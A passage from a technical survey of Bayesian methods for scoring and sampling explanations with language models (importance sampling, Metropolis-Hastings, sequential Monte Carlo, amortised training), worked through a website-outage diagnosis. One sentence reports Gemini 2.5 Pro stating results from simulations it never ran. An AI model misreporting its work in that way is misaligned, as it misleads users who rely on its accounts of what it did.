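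Becker and Soatto (2024), in *Cycles of Thought*, use the model to weight its own explanations. For a multiple-choice question q, their method samples N explanations and asks the model for the probability ρₙ that the question entails explanation eₙ. It then puts each explanation in the prompt and reads the model's probability for every answer. The confidence in answer a is a weighted average, which they call stable explanation confidence:

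p(a | q) ≈ Σ (ρₙ / R) · p(a | q, eₙ), with the sum over all N explanations and R = Σ ρₙ.

Suppose three explanations have entailment probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and lead the model to assign the certificate probabilities of 90%, 20% and 10%. The weighted average is 61%, compared with a plain average of 40%.

Becker and Soatto introduced the weights because the probability of an explanation's text is a poor guide to its quality. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, GPT-3.5's explanations for wrong answers were almost as probable per token as those for right answers. But a group of the explanations for wrong answers could be distinguished by their low entailment probabilities.

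Over five multiple-choice tests, with five samples per question, the method's average AUROC on GPT-4 Turbo was 0.859, compared with 0.801 for agreement between chains. Calibration did not improve. The weights may account for little of the gain in AUROC. In a separate comparison on GPT-3.5, averaging the answer probabilities without weights gave a mean AUROC of 0.805, and adding the weights raised it only to 0.811.

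For a diagnosis, entailment also tests the wrong relation. It tests whether the explanation follows from the evidence, but Bayes' rule needs to know how probable the evidence is if the explanation is true. A security warning doesn't entail an expired certificate, because other faults cause warnings too. The statement "the site failed and browsers showed a warning" does follow from the incident description, so it would get a high weight even though it doesn't explain the failure.

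### Splitting the judgement into factors

*BIRD* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) breaks a difficult probability judgement into smaller ones. It compares two outcomes, which here could be the certificate and the update. The model first sees only the general scenario. It writes ten sentences about situations that would favour each outcome, then condenses them into factors with possible values, such as "recent deployment", which can be yes or no.

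Next, the model rates 128 random combinations of factor values on a seven-step scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". Software converts the ratings into numbers and estimates how strongly each factor value favours each outcome. Only then does the model read the details of the case and mark which factor values they imply. The software averages over the factors that the case leaves open. For an outcome O and factor values f₁ to f_N, the combining formula is

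P(O | f₁, …, f_N) ≈ A / (A + B), where A = Π P(O | fⱼ) and B = Π (1 − P(O | fⱼ)), with each product over all N factors.

If one factor gives the certificate 80% and another gives it 70%, then A = 0.56 and B = 0.06, so the result is 90%. The formula assumes that the two outcomes were equally likely beforehand and that the factors are independent. If the model lists the same fact twice in different words, at 80% each time, the formula returns 94% instead of 80%.

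To test the method, Feng and colleagues took 350 pairs of details that supported the same outcome and had people judge which detail supported it more, or whether the two were equal. Each method had to give the details probabilities separately. BIRD with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model reached an F1 score (an accuracy measure from 0 to 1) of 0.59. GPT-4 with a chain of thought scored 0.29, slightly below the 0.33 expected from guessing, but it scored 0.54 when it was given both details together and only had to pick the stronger one. Models seem to distinguish levels of support better when they compare cases than when they rate one at a time, which is another reason to show a model the engineer's causes side by side.

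Estimating the probabilities added little to BIRD's score. With Llama 3.1, BIRD scored 0.588. A version that gave every factor value a fixed 75%, 50% or 25%, depending on whether it supported an outcome, was neutral or opposed it, scored 0.568. Most of the gain therefore came from listing the factors and noting whether each one supports or opposes an outcome, which an engineer could do on paper.

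BIRD's factor list often misses details that matter. *ANCHOR* (Qiu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that 12% of cases matched no factor under BIRD's original rules and got no answer. ANCHOR generates many more factors, groups them by theme, and searches the groups for those that fit the case. The added factors also overlap more, so ANCHOR adds a second model, a causal Bayesian network, in which factors can share a hidden cause. The outcome affects the hidden cause, which affects the factors.

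In the website case, the browser warning and the log entry could share a hidden cause, that the certificate fails its check. Suppose the check fails with probability 60% if the certificate expired and 5% if an update was faulty. Any number of reports of the failed check can then raise the odds of an expired certificate over a faulty update by a factor of at most 0.60/0.05 = 12. If the reports were treated as independent, each contributing a factor of 12, two of them would raise the odds by a factor of 144.

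ANCHOR averages this network's answer with the answer of a simpler model that treats the factors as independent. With Qwen2.5-72B, ANCHOR scored 0.606 on a larger version of the same kind of test, while BIRD scored 0.526 with its matching rules relaxed to cover nearly every case. Removing the causal network cut ANCHOR's score from 0.596 to 0.506 with the 72-billion-parameter model, but only from 0.572 to 0.558 with a 32-billion-parameter one. The language model decides which factors share a hidden cause, and Qiu and colleagues warn that the network can include connections the model invented.

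Both methods use the probability of the outcome given a factor, while Bayes' rule needs the probability of the factor given the outcome. Swapping the two is harmless when the priors are equal, because the ratios are then the same, but the engineer's priors are unequal. If only the certificate and the update are considered, the posterior odds of 2.4 to 1 give the certificate a probability of 71%, which already includes the priors. If the engineer took 2.4 as a likelihood ratio and multiplied it by the prior odds of 1 to 5, the certificate's probability would fall to 32%.

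These tests check whether a method ranks details as people do, so they don't show that explanations given a probability of 70% are right 70% of the time. BIRD also handles only two outcomes, as *BayesAgent* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) points out, so the engineer would have to compare the three causes in pairs.

### Sampling assumptions and checking the logic

An incident description rarely proves a cause by itself. Concluding from the security warning that the certificate is the cause requires added assumptions, such as "a faulty update would not trigger a warning", and people differ about which are reasonable. *Abductive Reasoning with Probabilistic Commonsense* (Cotnareanu, Roverato and colleagues, 2026) samples these assumptions instead of asking for probabilities.

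In their method, a language model translates the description S and a claim c into formal logic. It then proposes assumptions one at a time. After each one, a logic solver, a program that works out what follows from a set of statements, checks whether the claim is now proved or disproved. The search favours assumptions that leave few possibilities open, so it tends to reach a verdict in few steps. Each finished set of assumptions Lₖ stands for one person's common sense, and the estimate for the claim is

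(1/K) · Σ 1(S and Lₖ together prove c), with the sum over all K sets.

The method calls the claim true if the estimate is above one half. It was tested on a version of the logic test FOLIO from which annotators had removed obvious links, such as that a professor is a teacher. With Llama 3 8B, the method answered 82% of these questions correctly, compared with 71% for a vote over 20 chains. On CosmosQA, a reading test, the method scored 82% and the vote 80%. Cotnareanu and colleagues attribute the smaller gain partly to the model's mistakes in translating text into logic.

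Unlike an ordinary chain of thought, the solver guarantees that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but it can't verify that the assumptions are true. The estimate is meant to be the share of people who would blame the certificate, so if most people wrongly believe that updates never cause warnings, the method will reproduce their mistake. The search also treats all ways of completing an argument as equally likely, which Cotnareanu and colleagues call unrealistic. They criticise an earlier method for multiplying the probabilities of successive assumptions as if they were independent. This is the same error as counting the log entry as fresh evidence.

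### Whether the model's probabilities fit together

Priors and likelihoods from a model are of little use if they contradict each other. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) looked for such contradictions using Dutch books, which are sets of bets that lose money whatever happens. If a model gives 60% to one outcome and 50% to the only alternative, a bettor using those probabilities should be willing to pay 1.10 for a pair of bets that together return 1.

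The study asked three models for probabilities in 30 forecasting scenarios. When each question was asked in a separate chat, more than half of the scenarios contained a contradiction for almost every combination of model and probability rule. When the related questions were asked in one conversation, contradictions fell to 10% of scenarios for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to a single scenario for Gemma 4 31B. The engineer should therefore ask for all the priors in one prompt and all the likelihoods in another. Putting both sets in one conversation is riskier because a model that has already rated the certificate as the likely explanation could give likelihoods that match.

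A model's earlier answers can influence its later ones. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet that a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The models estimated who was the doctor, before and after learning that one of them had performed surgery. They also estimated the likelihoods, meaning how many doctors and how many nurses perform surgery. Their updated estimates were close to what Bayes' rule gives, but depended on the order of the questions. When Claude stated the likelihoods first, its updated estimate was 100% in all 210 sessions. When it stated them last, the median was 95%.

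In 99% to 100% of trials, the models estimated that exactly 0% of nurses perform surgery. A likelihood of zero permanently rules out an explanation, regardless of its prior or later evidence. If the model gave the website evidence a 0% likelihood assuming a faulty update, the certificate's posterior would rise from 68% to 94%. The software should reject zeros and query the model again, or replace them with a small value the engineer chose in advance.

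Multiplying priors by likelihoods is no longer the weak point. Filbry and colleagues asked models to work out which of eight classes a protein from an invented family belonged to, given the exact priors, the likelihood formulas and the results of up to six experiments. Without reasoning, the models' final probability for the true class was at least 30 percentage points lower than that of an exact Bayesian calculation that chose its own experiments. With reasoning, newer open models came close to the exact answer. In a harder version, the likelihoods had no simple formula. Without tools, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified the need for a simulation but reported results from simulations it had never run. When it could run Python code, it matched the exact method.

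Those prompts supplied the correct inputs, so the test doesn't show whether a model's own estimates about certificates and updates are accurate. *BASIL* (2025) uses a check that doesn't require known causes, comparing the posterior a model outputs with the one Bayes' rule gives from the model's own prior and likelihood. If the model outputs 90% for the certificate and the calculation gives 68%, at least one of the model's figures is wrong.

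### Detail and fluency

Adding detail to an explanation can make it more convincing, but it can't make it more probable. "The certificate expired because the renewal job failed" can't be more probable than "the certificate expired". Multiplying the prior by the likelihood accounts for this. If the shorter explanation has a prior of 0.10 and failed renewal jobs cause 40% of expired certificates, the longer one has a prior of 0.04. With a likelihood of 0.60 for both, the longer explanation scores 0.024 and the shorter one 0.060.

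A model's stated priors may break this rule. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested Jev, an AI decision model, on a classic task from psychology. Jev had to say whether a person was more likely to have a certain occupation, or to have that occupation and also belong to an activist group. It answered correctly all 500 times with the original wording and incorrectly all 500 times with an edited version. Jev may have learned the answer to a famous puzzle without learning the rule behind it. When one candidate explanation is a more detailed version of another, the engineer's software can check that the more detailed one doesn't have a higher prior.

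Fluent writing is harder to correct for, because it can raise the likelihood that a model assigns. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) studies this effect in models that judge answers about images. It compares their verdicts on 96 wrong and 84 right answers with and without a persuasive explanation. Its controls, which are easy to copy, include an empty, generic explanation and an explanation taken from a different question. If an unrelated explanation raises the model's score for the certificate as much as the real one does, the increase comes from the presence of an argument and not its content.

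Longer reasoning does not indicate a better explanation either. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) had models explain how two apparently contradictory statements could both be true. Unsuccessful explanations took more tokens on average than successful ones, even after the analysis controlled for the difficulty of each pair. Another model judged which explanations succeeded, so the result depends partly on that model's preferences. To limit the influence of style, the engineer can reduce every candidate to one plain sentence of similar length before asking for its likelihood.

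### Choosing a cause and thinking of one

Scoring works only on causes that someone has listed, and models are much better at choosing from a list than at writing one. In their survey of abduction, Salimi and colleagues tested eleven models on both tasks. The clearest comparison uses DDXPlus, a set of medical cases. GPT-5.4 placed the right diagnosis in its top three in 98.7% of cases when it ranked a given list, but in only 63.0% when it had to come up with the diagnoses itself. Strict matching of disease names may account for part of this gap.

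Even with a list, long stories with scattered clues remained difficult. On murder mysteries from the MuSR test, the best model, GPT-4o, named the right culprit in 68.0% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 60.8%, while people averaged 92.1%. On another set of detective stories, GPT-5.4 scored 42.9%, close to the human average of 47%. On short everyday scenarios with two possible explanations to choose between, GPT-5.4 scored 87.2% and people 91.4%.

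A website failure resembles the medical cases more than the murder mysteries, because most of its possible causes are well known. The engineer can add every cause from the old incident records to those in the chains and have the model score the combined list. If the medical results carry over, a fuller list could improve the diagnosis more than further work on the likelihoods would.

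## Reweighting and resampling explanations towards a posterior

With three listed causes, the engineer can multiply each prior by its likelihood and normalize to get the posterior. When an explanation has several parts, as in "an update changed a password, the renewal job failed and the certificate ran out at midnight", there are too many combinations to list. The engineer has to sample explanations from a language model instead, but the model doesn't generate them in proportion to their posterior probabilities. Three statistical methods can correct for this. Importance sampling reweights explanations after they are drawn, Metropolis-Hastings accepts or rejects revisions one at a time, and sequential Monte Carlo reweights, copies and revises a whole population. All three need a probability that is hard to get from a language model, and several published systems leave it out.

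### Importance sampling

Write h for an explanation, e for the evidence and q(h) for the proposal distribution, the one from which the explanations actually come.

1. Draw N explanations from q.
2. Give each draw the importance weight w(h) = P(h) · P(e | h) / q(h), which is prior times likelihood, divided by the proposal probability.
3. Divide every weight by the sum of all N weights.
4. Add up the weights of the draws that give the same explanation. The total estimates its posterior probability.

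If the model proposes an explanation three times too often, each draw of that explanation gets a third of the usual weight. The engineer left out this correction when multiplying the shares of chains by the likelihoods and getting 83% for the certificate. Here are the weights for the twenty chains, using the shares as estimates of q.

| Candidate explanation | Chains | Prior × likelihood | Share | Weight per chain | Total weight | Weighted share |
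|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty update | 12 | 0.0250 | 0.60 | 0.042 | 0.500 | 28% |
| Expired certificate | 5 | 0.0600 | 0.25 | 0.240 | 1.200 | 68% |
| Network failure | 3 | 0.0038 | 0.15 | 0.025 | 0.076 | 4% |

The weighted shares must equal the posterior from the direct calculation, because dividing by shares that come from the same twenty chains cancels the counts. The chains supplied the list of causes but did not affect the probabilities. Reweighting is useful when the chains contain information that isn't in the table. For example, if every chain also estimates how long the repair will take, the weighted average of those estimates is the expected repair time given the evidence, while a plain average would mostly reflect the twelve update chains.

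The effective sample size indicates how precise such an average is:

effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w², with both sums over all N draws.

The effective sample size for the engineer's chains is 1.776² / 0.311, or about 10, so the twenty weighted chains are equivalent to about ten equally weighted ones. If a single chain held all the weight, it would be 1. The formula covers only the explanations in the sample, so it cannot show whether the true cause is missing.

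The quantity q(h) is hard to compute because it is a sum over every chain and every wording that leads to h. Counting chains gives a usable estimate when the same three causes keep coming up. But if twenty chains give twenty different detailed explanations, every share is 1/20, and the counts contain almost no information about q.

### Drawing from a prompt without the evidence

Domke (2025), in *Large Language Bayes*, avoids computing either q(h) or the prior P(h) by leaving the data out of the prompt. The draws then come from the model's prior, so q(h) and P(h) cancel and the weight is just the likelihood.

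In Domke's version, the explanations are small statistical programs. A user describes a problem in plain words, and Llama 3.3 70B writes 1,024 programs that might explain how the data arose. Ordinary software fits each program to the data and estimates its marginal likelihood, the probability of the data under the program, averaged over its unknown parameters. The final prediction is the average of the programs' predictions, weighted by marginal likelihood.

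One test problem was to predict whether it would rain the next day, given 22 days of records. Only eight of the days were wet, but they came in runs and included the last three. A plain average over the 960 programs that worked gave a 57% chance of rain, and the weighted average gave 79%. Nearly all the weight belonged to one program, which modelled dependence over several days. In a problem about opinion polls, one program again had essentially all the weight, and the result was not clearly better than the plain average. When one draw out of a thousand has nearly all the posterior weight, another thousand draws could easily put most of it on a different program.

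Domke also shows how many draws the method needs. For a given accuracy, the number grows in proportion to

1 + χ² = Σ P(h | e)² / q(h), with the sum over all explanations h,

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the posterior and the proposal. The sum is largest when the proposal rarely produces explanations that the posterior favours. For the engineer's original prompt, which included the security warning, it is about 2.0. If the engineer left out the evidence and the model named causes at the rates of its stated priors, it would be about 4.6. Twenty chains would then be worth only about four, and about 12% of such samples would contain no certificate chain at all. Leaving out the evidence makes the weights easy to compute, but the engineer has to draw more than twice as many chains for the same precision.

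### Metropolis-Hastings

When a model critiques and revises its sampled explanations, each explanation's share of the samples shifts towards whatever the critique prompt favours. Metropolis-Hastings, which dates from 1953, adds a rule for accepting or rejecting revisions that keeps the explanations' shares in proportion to their posterior probabilities.

1. Start with any explanation h.
2. Have the model propose a revision h′. Call the probability of this proposal q(h′ | h).
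3. Compute the acceptance probability

   α = min(1, [P(h′) · P(e | h′) · q(h | h′)] / [P(h) · P(e | h) · q(h′ | h)]).

4. Move to h′ with probability α. Otherwise stay at h and count it again.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times. The share of steps spent at each explanation estimates its posterior probability.

The two q terms form the proposal ratio, which compensates for revisions that go one way more often than the other. Suppose the only candidates are the update and the certificate, and a critique prompt turns the update into the certificate 30% of the time and the certificate into the update 10% of the time. The certificate's prior times likelihood is 2.4 times the update's, so the rule accepts 80% of the moves to the certificate and all the moves back. Of 100 steps at the update, 24 lead to the certificate, and of 100 steps at the certificate, 10 lead back. In the long run, the chain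 therefore spends 2.4 times as many steps at the certificate as at the update, which matches the ratio of their prior times likelihood.

| Acceptance rule | Long-run odds of certificate to update | Certificate's share |
|---|---|---|
| Full ratio | 2.4 to 1 | 71% |
| Proposal ratio left out | 7.2 to 1 | 88% |
| Prior and proposal ratio left out | 36 to 1 | 97% |

If the rule uses the likelihood alone, the procedure still converges, but to the wrong distribution. Unfiltered revisions would spend three times as many steps at the certificate as at the update, and the rule multiplies those 3 to 1 odds by the likelihood ratio of 12, which gives 36 to 1. The 3 to 1 odds have replaced the prior, which favoured the update by 5 to 1. With more steps, the procedure therefore gets closer to 97% for the certificate instead of the correct 71%.

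The shortcut would be exact if unfiltered revisions satisfied detailed balance with respect to the prior, but there is no reason to expect that from a prompt designed to improve explanations. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) uses a similar shortcut to select training tasks for a model. It writes out the omitted factor and notes that an edit that can be undone is not necessarily as likely in reverse.

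Even the full rule guarantees the right shares only in the long run, and only if revisions can reach every explanation and don't move in a fixed cycle. *BayesPrompt* (2026), which applies the full rule to the text of prompts, adds that in practice the rule also needs a good starting point and proposals that move around quickly.

The proposal ratio is the hard part to compute. It requires the probability that the model would turn h into h′ and the probability that it would turn h′ back into exactly h. If the model reasons before it revises, each probability is a sum over all possible reasoning. Earlier systems had an easier task. *A Block Metropolis-Hastings Sampler for Controllable Energy-based Text Generation* (2023) prompted an open model, Flan-T5-XXL, to paraphrase whole sentences and used that model's own probabilities in the acceptance rule.

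### Priors in words and stand-in models

*Textual Bayes* (Ross, Vouitsis and colleagues, 2025) keeps the full ratio even when a closed model writes the proposals. It estimates the missing probabilities with open models, so the accuracy of the correction depends on how closely their probabilities match the closed model's. The method samples prompts instead of explanations. It looks for prompts that lead a model to answer a small set of training questions correctly, then uses several of them to answer new questions.

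They also have a convenient way to state a prior. A person writes constraints in plain language, and a prompt's prior probability is the probability that a model would write it given those constraints. An engineer could do the same for causes, for example with the constraint "a single fault, in a part of the system that changed this month".

On 100 questions about research papers, this method had a calibration error of 17.7 points and an accuracy of 60.9%, compared with 26.2 points and 56.5% for repeated sampling with one fixed prompt. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a simpler method that varied the system message had a slightly lower calibration error (19.7 points against 22.0) but solved only half as many problems. Ross and colleagues also let the user raise the likelihood to a power above 1, which often improves results in practice but makes the posterior more concentrated than Bayes'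 rule warrants. The posterior is over prompts, so it represents uncertainty about how to ask the question, which is only part of the uncertainty about what broke the website.

### Sampling from a sharpened distribution

*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) uses Metropolis-Hastings for a different purpose, to get better answers from a base model without further training. Its target is the power distribution, in which the probability of a whole text x is proportional to p(x)^α, where p is the model's own distribution and α is greater than 1. This sharpens the choice between complete texts, unlike lowering the temperature, which sharpens each choice of token separately. The algorithm picks a random position in a text, regenerates everything after it, and accepts or rejects the new version according to how probable the two versions are.

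The acceptance rule needs no shortcut in this case because the target is a distribution over exact texts, not explanations, and the model supplies the probability of every text and every regenerated passage. But the target has no separate prior or likelihood, so it isn't the posterior of an explanation given the evidence.

The four-chain example from the start, in which the certificate had the most probable chain but the update had two chains, shows the difference. Setting α = 4 raises the certificate's share from 30% to 46% and lowers the update's from 50% to 45%. The certificate moves ahead without any new evidence about certificates, because all its probability is in one chain.

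Sharpening also strengthens the preference for short texts that spoiled the probability-weighted votes described earlier. Richardson, Feng and colleagues, in *CoTs as Tractable Probabilistic Programs*, work out when length decides the matter. If one chain has a better average log-probability per step than another, the total probability still favours it only if

n₁ / n₂ < |m₂| / |m₁|,

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of steps and m₁ and m₂ are the averages. They asked a Llama model whether a sea kayak fits into a normal car. The three steps towards "no" had scores of 0.839, 0.99 and 0.951, and the two steps towards "yes" had 0.921 and 0.92. The average favours "no", but the product favours "yes", by 0.85 to 0.79, because it has one factor fewer.

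Metropolis-Hastings is also slow on long texts. According to *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026), the plain version has to regenerate full-length texts repeatedly, and the number of steps before it converges can grow exponentially. The paper adopts a remedy from Karan and Du, which builds the text in blocks, runs the accept-or-reject steps at each length, and starts the next length from the result.

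### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo keeps a population of explanations, called particles, and introduces the evidence gradually. Its intermediate targets are

p_β(h) ∝ P(h) · P(e | h)^β,

with β rising from 0, which gives the prior, to 1, which gives the posterior. This gradual introduction is called tempering. For the website, halfway through at β = 0.5, the update has 49%, the certificate 34% and the network 17%.

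1. Draw N particles from the prior and give them equal weights.
2. Raise β by a small amount d, and multiply each particle's weight by P(e | h)^d.
3. Rescale the weights to add up to 1 and compute the effective sample size, which is now 1 / Σ w².
4. If it is below a threshold such as N/2, resample: draw N particles from the population in proportion to their weights, with repeats allowed, and make the weights equal again.
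5. Have the model revise each particle, and accept or reject the revision with the Metropolis-Hastings rule for the current β.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until β reaches 1.

Resampling moves effort to the better explanations but adds no new ones. If the engineer resampled the twenty weighted chains, about 14 of the new twenty would blame the certificate, all copies of the same five originals. Step 5 is meant to restore variety, and it needs the same proposal ratio as before.

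A system can also skip the accept-or-reject step and put the correction into the weights. In a version that uses the full likelihood in every round, the weight of a revised explanation h′ is

w = P(e | h′) · p(h′ | h) / q(h′ | h, e),

where p(h′ | h) is the probability of the revision under the prior, without the evidence, and q(h′ | h, e) is the probability with which the model actually proposed it. The hard quantity is this last fraction, since both parts are sums over unseen reasoning.

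### Verbalized Particle Posterior

*Verbalized Particle Posterior* (Zhang, Lian and Li, 2026) applies both Metropolis-Hastings and sequential Monte Carlo to hypotheses in plain English. It builds on verbalized machine learning, in which one call to a language model applies a written rule to new cases and another rewrites the rule based on its mistakes. That procedure produces a single rule and accepts every rewrite, so one bad rewrite can replace a good rule. Zhang and colleagues instead keep ten rules as particles.

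A rule's likelihood is calculated from the model's predictions when it applies the rule to labelled examples. Each right prediction multiplies the likelihood by 0.95, and each wrong one multiplies it by 0.05. For numerical predictions, the log-likelihood falls as the squared error grows. The method therefore works with any model that returns an answer, even if token probabilities are unavailable.

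In the Metropolis-Hastings version, the model sees a rule's results on a batch of ten examples and proposes a rewrite. The software accepts it with probability

α = min(1, P(batch | new rule) / P(batch | old rule)).

A rewrite that does at least as well on the batch always replaces the old rule, and one that gets one more example wrong replaces it only one time in 19. The formula leaves out both the prior and the proposal ratio, because the software cannot compute the probability of a rule's text. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this breaks the balance the guarantee depends on. They describe the method as targeting a distribution close to the posterior, but don't measure how close. In the website calculation above, the same omission raised the certificate from 71% to 97%.

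The sequential Monte Carlo version weights each rule by its likelihood on the latest 40 examples, after dividing the log-likelihood by a number that falls from 10 to 1 during training. Without that division, a rule that gets all 40 examples right would outweigh one that gets 20 right by more than 10^25 to 1. Dividing by 10 reduces the ratio to 361 to 1. When the effective sample size drops below 5, the software resamples the rules. The model then rewrites every rule, at a temperature of 0.3 for rules above the median score and 1.0 for those below, so weak rules change more.

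This version departs further from the steps listed above. The software accepts every rewrite, and in each round it recomputes the weights from scratch instead of multiplying in only the new evidence. Examples that helped select the surviving rules during resampling are therefore counted again in those rules' weights. The final weights are also based on only 40 of the 100 training examples. Zhang and colleagues call the weighting a pragmatic scheme, not a formal sampler, and the weights are better read as scores than as posterior probabilities.

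The method worked well for finding rules. In the sum-parity task, Llama 3 70B was given sequences of four integers, each labelled 1 or 0, and had to infer that the label is 1 when the sum is even. The table shows average accuracy over three repetitions.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One run of verbalized machine learning | 87.2% |
| Unweighted vote of five runs | 67.2% |
| Best of five runs, chosen by test result | 100% |
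| Ten particles, Metropolis-Hastings | 90.6% |
| Ten particles, sequential Monte Carlo | 100% |

In one repetition, only one of the five runs found the true rule. The other four scored about 50%, as random guessing would, and the vote scored 61.7%. As on hard questions, the right answer was in the sample but outnumbered. The weights fix this because they depend on how well a rule fits the labelled examples, not on how many particles contain it.

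The comparison doesn't show that a whole posterior is necessary. The true rule fits every training example and the others fit about half, so picking the one run with the best training score would probably have found it too. Zhang and colleagues don't report that baseline. Their method also took about three times as long as the five separate runs.

They attribute 22 percentage points of accuracy on this task to the accept-or-reject step, because accuracy fell from 97.2% to 75.0% when the software accepted every rewrite. But Metropolis-Hastings with ten particles scored 90.6% in the main comparison, 97.2% in this one and 75.6% in a test of different population sizes. Each figure comes from three repetitions with 60 test cases, so a difference of 22 points could be mostly chance.

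In the same experiment, the effective sample size stayed at about 9 out of 10 in the later rounds of a typical run on sum parity. Yet in one population that Zhang and colleagues quote, the ten particles were just four wordings of the same rule. This was harmless because the rule was true, but the effective sample size would have been just as high if every particle had stated the same false rule. Equal weights don't imply different explanations, so the engineer should group the particles by meaning before interpreting the effective sample size.

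The likelihood also requires many observations that each rule can predict, and a single website failure provides only a few. The method is better suited to a question about the hundred old incidents, such as which conditions distinguish nights with a certificate failure from nights with a network failure.

### What leaving out the correction costs

*A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery* (Wahl, Schenk and colleagues, 2026) uses sequential Monte Carlo to find scientific explanations in the form of simulation programs. In its system, ModelSMC, Claude Sonnet 4.6 revises each program after reading feedback on how well it fits the data. ModelSMC then runs the new program many times, estimates the likelihood of the real data from the simulated results, and weights the program by that likelihood. The researchers derive an exact weight that includes the fraction p/q, but they drop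 the fraction because they can't compute it.

An idealised version of the system provably converges to the posterior, assuming that the proposals match the prior and can reach every plausible program, and that the likelihoods are exact. In a test with 20 known candidates, where uniform random picks replace the language model, the true candidate comes to dominate the population. But uniform picks make the missing fraction the same for every candidate, so this test can't show what happens when a language model makes the proposals.

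A variant with a single program and no weighting or resampling reached a better median fit than the full system on all three tasks: an epidemic, potassium regulation in the kidney and the electrical activity of neurons. The reason to use a population of programs is therefore to see which families of explanation fit. The results were consistent on the neuron data, where extensions with one type of slow potassium current ranked first in nine of ten runs. This is some evidence for the current, but it could also happen if Claude proposes and refines the same familiar mechanism every time.

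Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, keep the correction and measure its effect. The task is to identify a hidden Python function from example inputs and outputs. A model writes 64 candidate programs, and the software discards those that contradict an example. It treats programs that give the same outputs on a set of test inputs as one explanation, which addresses the problem of different wordings. It then requests the output for a new input and stops when one group holds more than half the weight. If the effective sample size falls below 4, the model writes new programs with all the examples so far in its prompt.

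The prior is the model's distribution under the first prompt, before any new outputs. A program that fits every example gets the weight

w = (probability of the code under the first prompt) / (probability of the code under the current prompt).

This is an approximation, because the model reasons before it writes code and the software ignores that reasoning. For comparison, Chan and Cotterell also computed exact weights for the complete responses, and tried equal weights for all programs that fit the examples. Leaving out the correction gives equal weights, since the likelihood of each example is either 0 or 1.

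On 100 problems, the approximate and exact weights performed about equally well for all six models. Equal weights required between 1.0 and 2.5 more examples on average. Olmo 3 7B, for example, needed an average of 8.8 examples with equal weights and 6.3 with approximate or exact weights. Final accuracy did not differ significantly, but a test on 100 problems could have missed a difference of several points. For short programs, ignoring the reasoning seems harmless, while leaving out the correction seems to require a few more examples. The result may not carry over to ModelSMC, whose programs can run to hundreds of lines and change over many rounds.

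The weights were a minor problem compared with the prior and the proposals. Depending on the model, 34% to 63% of runs ended with a wrong program, and in a further 13% to 49% no candidate fitted the examples. Chan and Cotterell prove that, with an exact posterior, the procedure returns a wrong group only if some wrong group fits every answer so far and has a higher prior than the true one. In their tests the models' priors were badly overconfident, so this was common. The engineer should therefore take priors from incident records where possible.

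The method also requires the probability of a program under two prompts, which providers of closed models may not share. Its way of choosing questions is easier to copy, because it needs only the weighted shares. Any answer to a question supplies at least −log₂(m) bits of information, where m is the probability of the most likely answer. If looking up the certificate's end date settles whether the certificate is the cause, the more likely answer has a probability of 68%, so the check supplies at least 0.56 bits. A check that settles only whether the network failed is 96% likely to return "no" and supplies at least 0.06 bits, so the engineer should look at the certificate first.

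## Training a model to propose explanations in proportion to their probability

Importance sampling, Metropolis-Hastings and sequential Monte Carlo start from scratch with every new incident. If the engineer needs 500 model calls to get a decent sample for tonight's failure, next month's failure will take another 500. Amortised inference moves that work into training. The engineer trains the model once so that its ordinary draws follow the posterior, and after that twenty explanations take twenty calls. If training took as much compute as 100,000 calls, it would save compute overall after a little over 200 incidents. These figures are invented, but the method probably suits a hosting company better than someone who looks after one website.

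### Matching a distribution instead of maximising a reward

Plain reinforcement learning trains a model to always give the best-scoring answer, rather than to propose answers in proportion to their probability, because this earns the highest average reward. Suppose the reward for naming a cause is its prior times its likelihood, which was 0.0250 for the update, 0.0600 for the certificate and 0.0038 for the network. A model that named the causes in proportion to these scores would earn 0.048 on average. A model that always named the certificate would earn 0.060, so training favours it, even though the posterior probability that something else broke the site is 32%.

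*Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (Hu, Jain and colleagues, 2023) shows the difference with random numbers, which language models are bad at drawing. The researchers prompted GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, for a random integer between 0 and 100. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reward-maximising method, trained the model to write valid numbers but left their distribution very uneven. Every valid number earned the same reward, so maximising reward did not require a more even distribution. The researchers' own method, which trains the model to match a target distribution, cut the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution from 3.37 to about 0.0001, where zero is a perfect match.

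Some kinds of reinforcement learning can also match a distribution. When the reward includes a bonus for randomness, the best policy spreads its probability across different answers. Hu and colleagues note that, for text, their objective is equivalent to one used in this kind of reinforcement learning.

### TRICE and chains that reach a known answer

Phan and colleagues, who treat the chain as a latent variable, built a training method called TRICE on that idea. It needs questions with correct answers, but doesn't need written reasoning. For each question x with correct answer y, the goal is to increase the logarithm of p(y | x), the total probability of all the chains z that end in y. Training should therefore make each chain more probable in proportion to p(z | x, y), its posterior probability given the correct answer. TRICE samples from that posterior with a simple form of Metropolis-Hastings.

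1. Store one chain for each question. For this first chain, the prompt may include the correct answer and ask for reasoning that leads to it.
2. Draw a new chain from the question alone.
3. If the new chain ends in the right answer, replace the stored one. Otherwise keep the stored one.
4. Adjust the model to make the stored chains more probable, leaving out any that end in a wrong answer, and repeat from step 2.

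The proposal ratio, which is hard to compute for revisions, cancels here because the new chains come from the prior. The acceptance rule is therefore correct for a fixed model. But the model changes during training, and on hard questions the stored chains can be out of date. If the model answers a question correctly 5% of the time, a new chain replaces the stored one only about once in 20 attempts.

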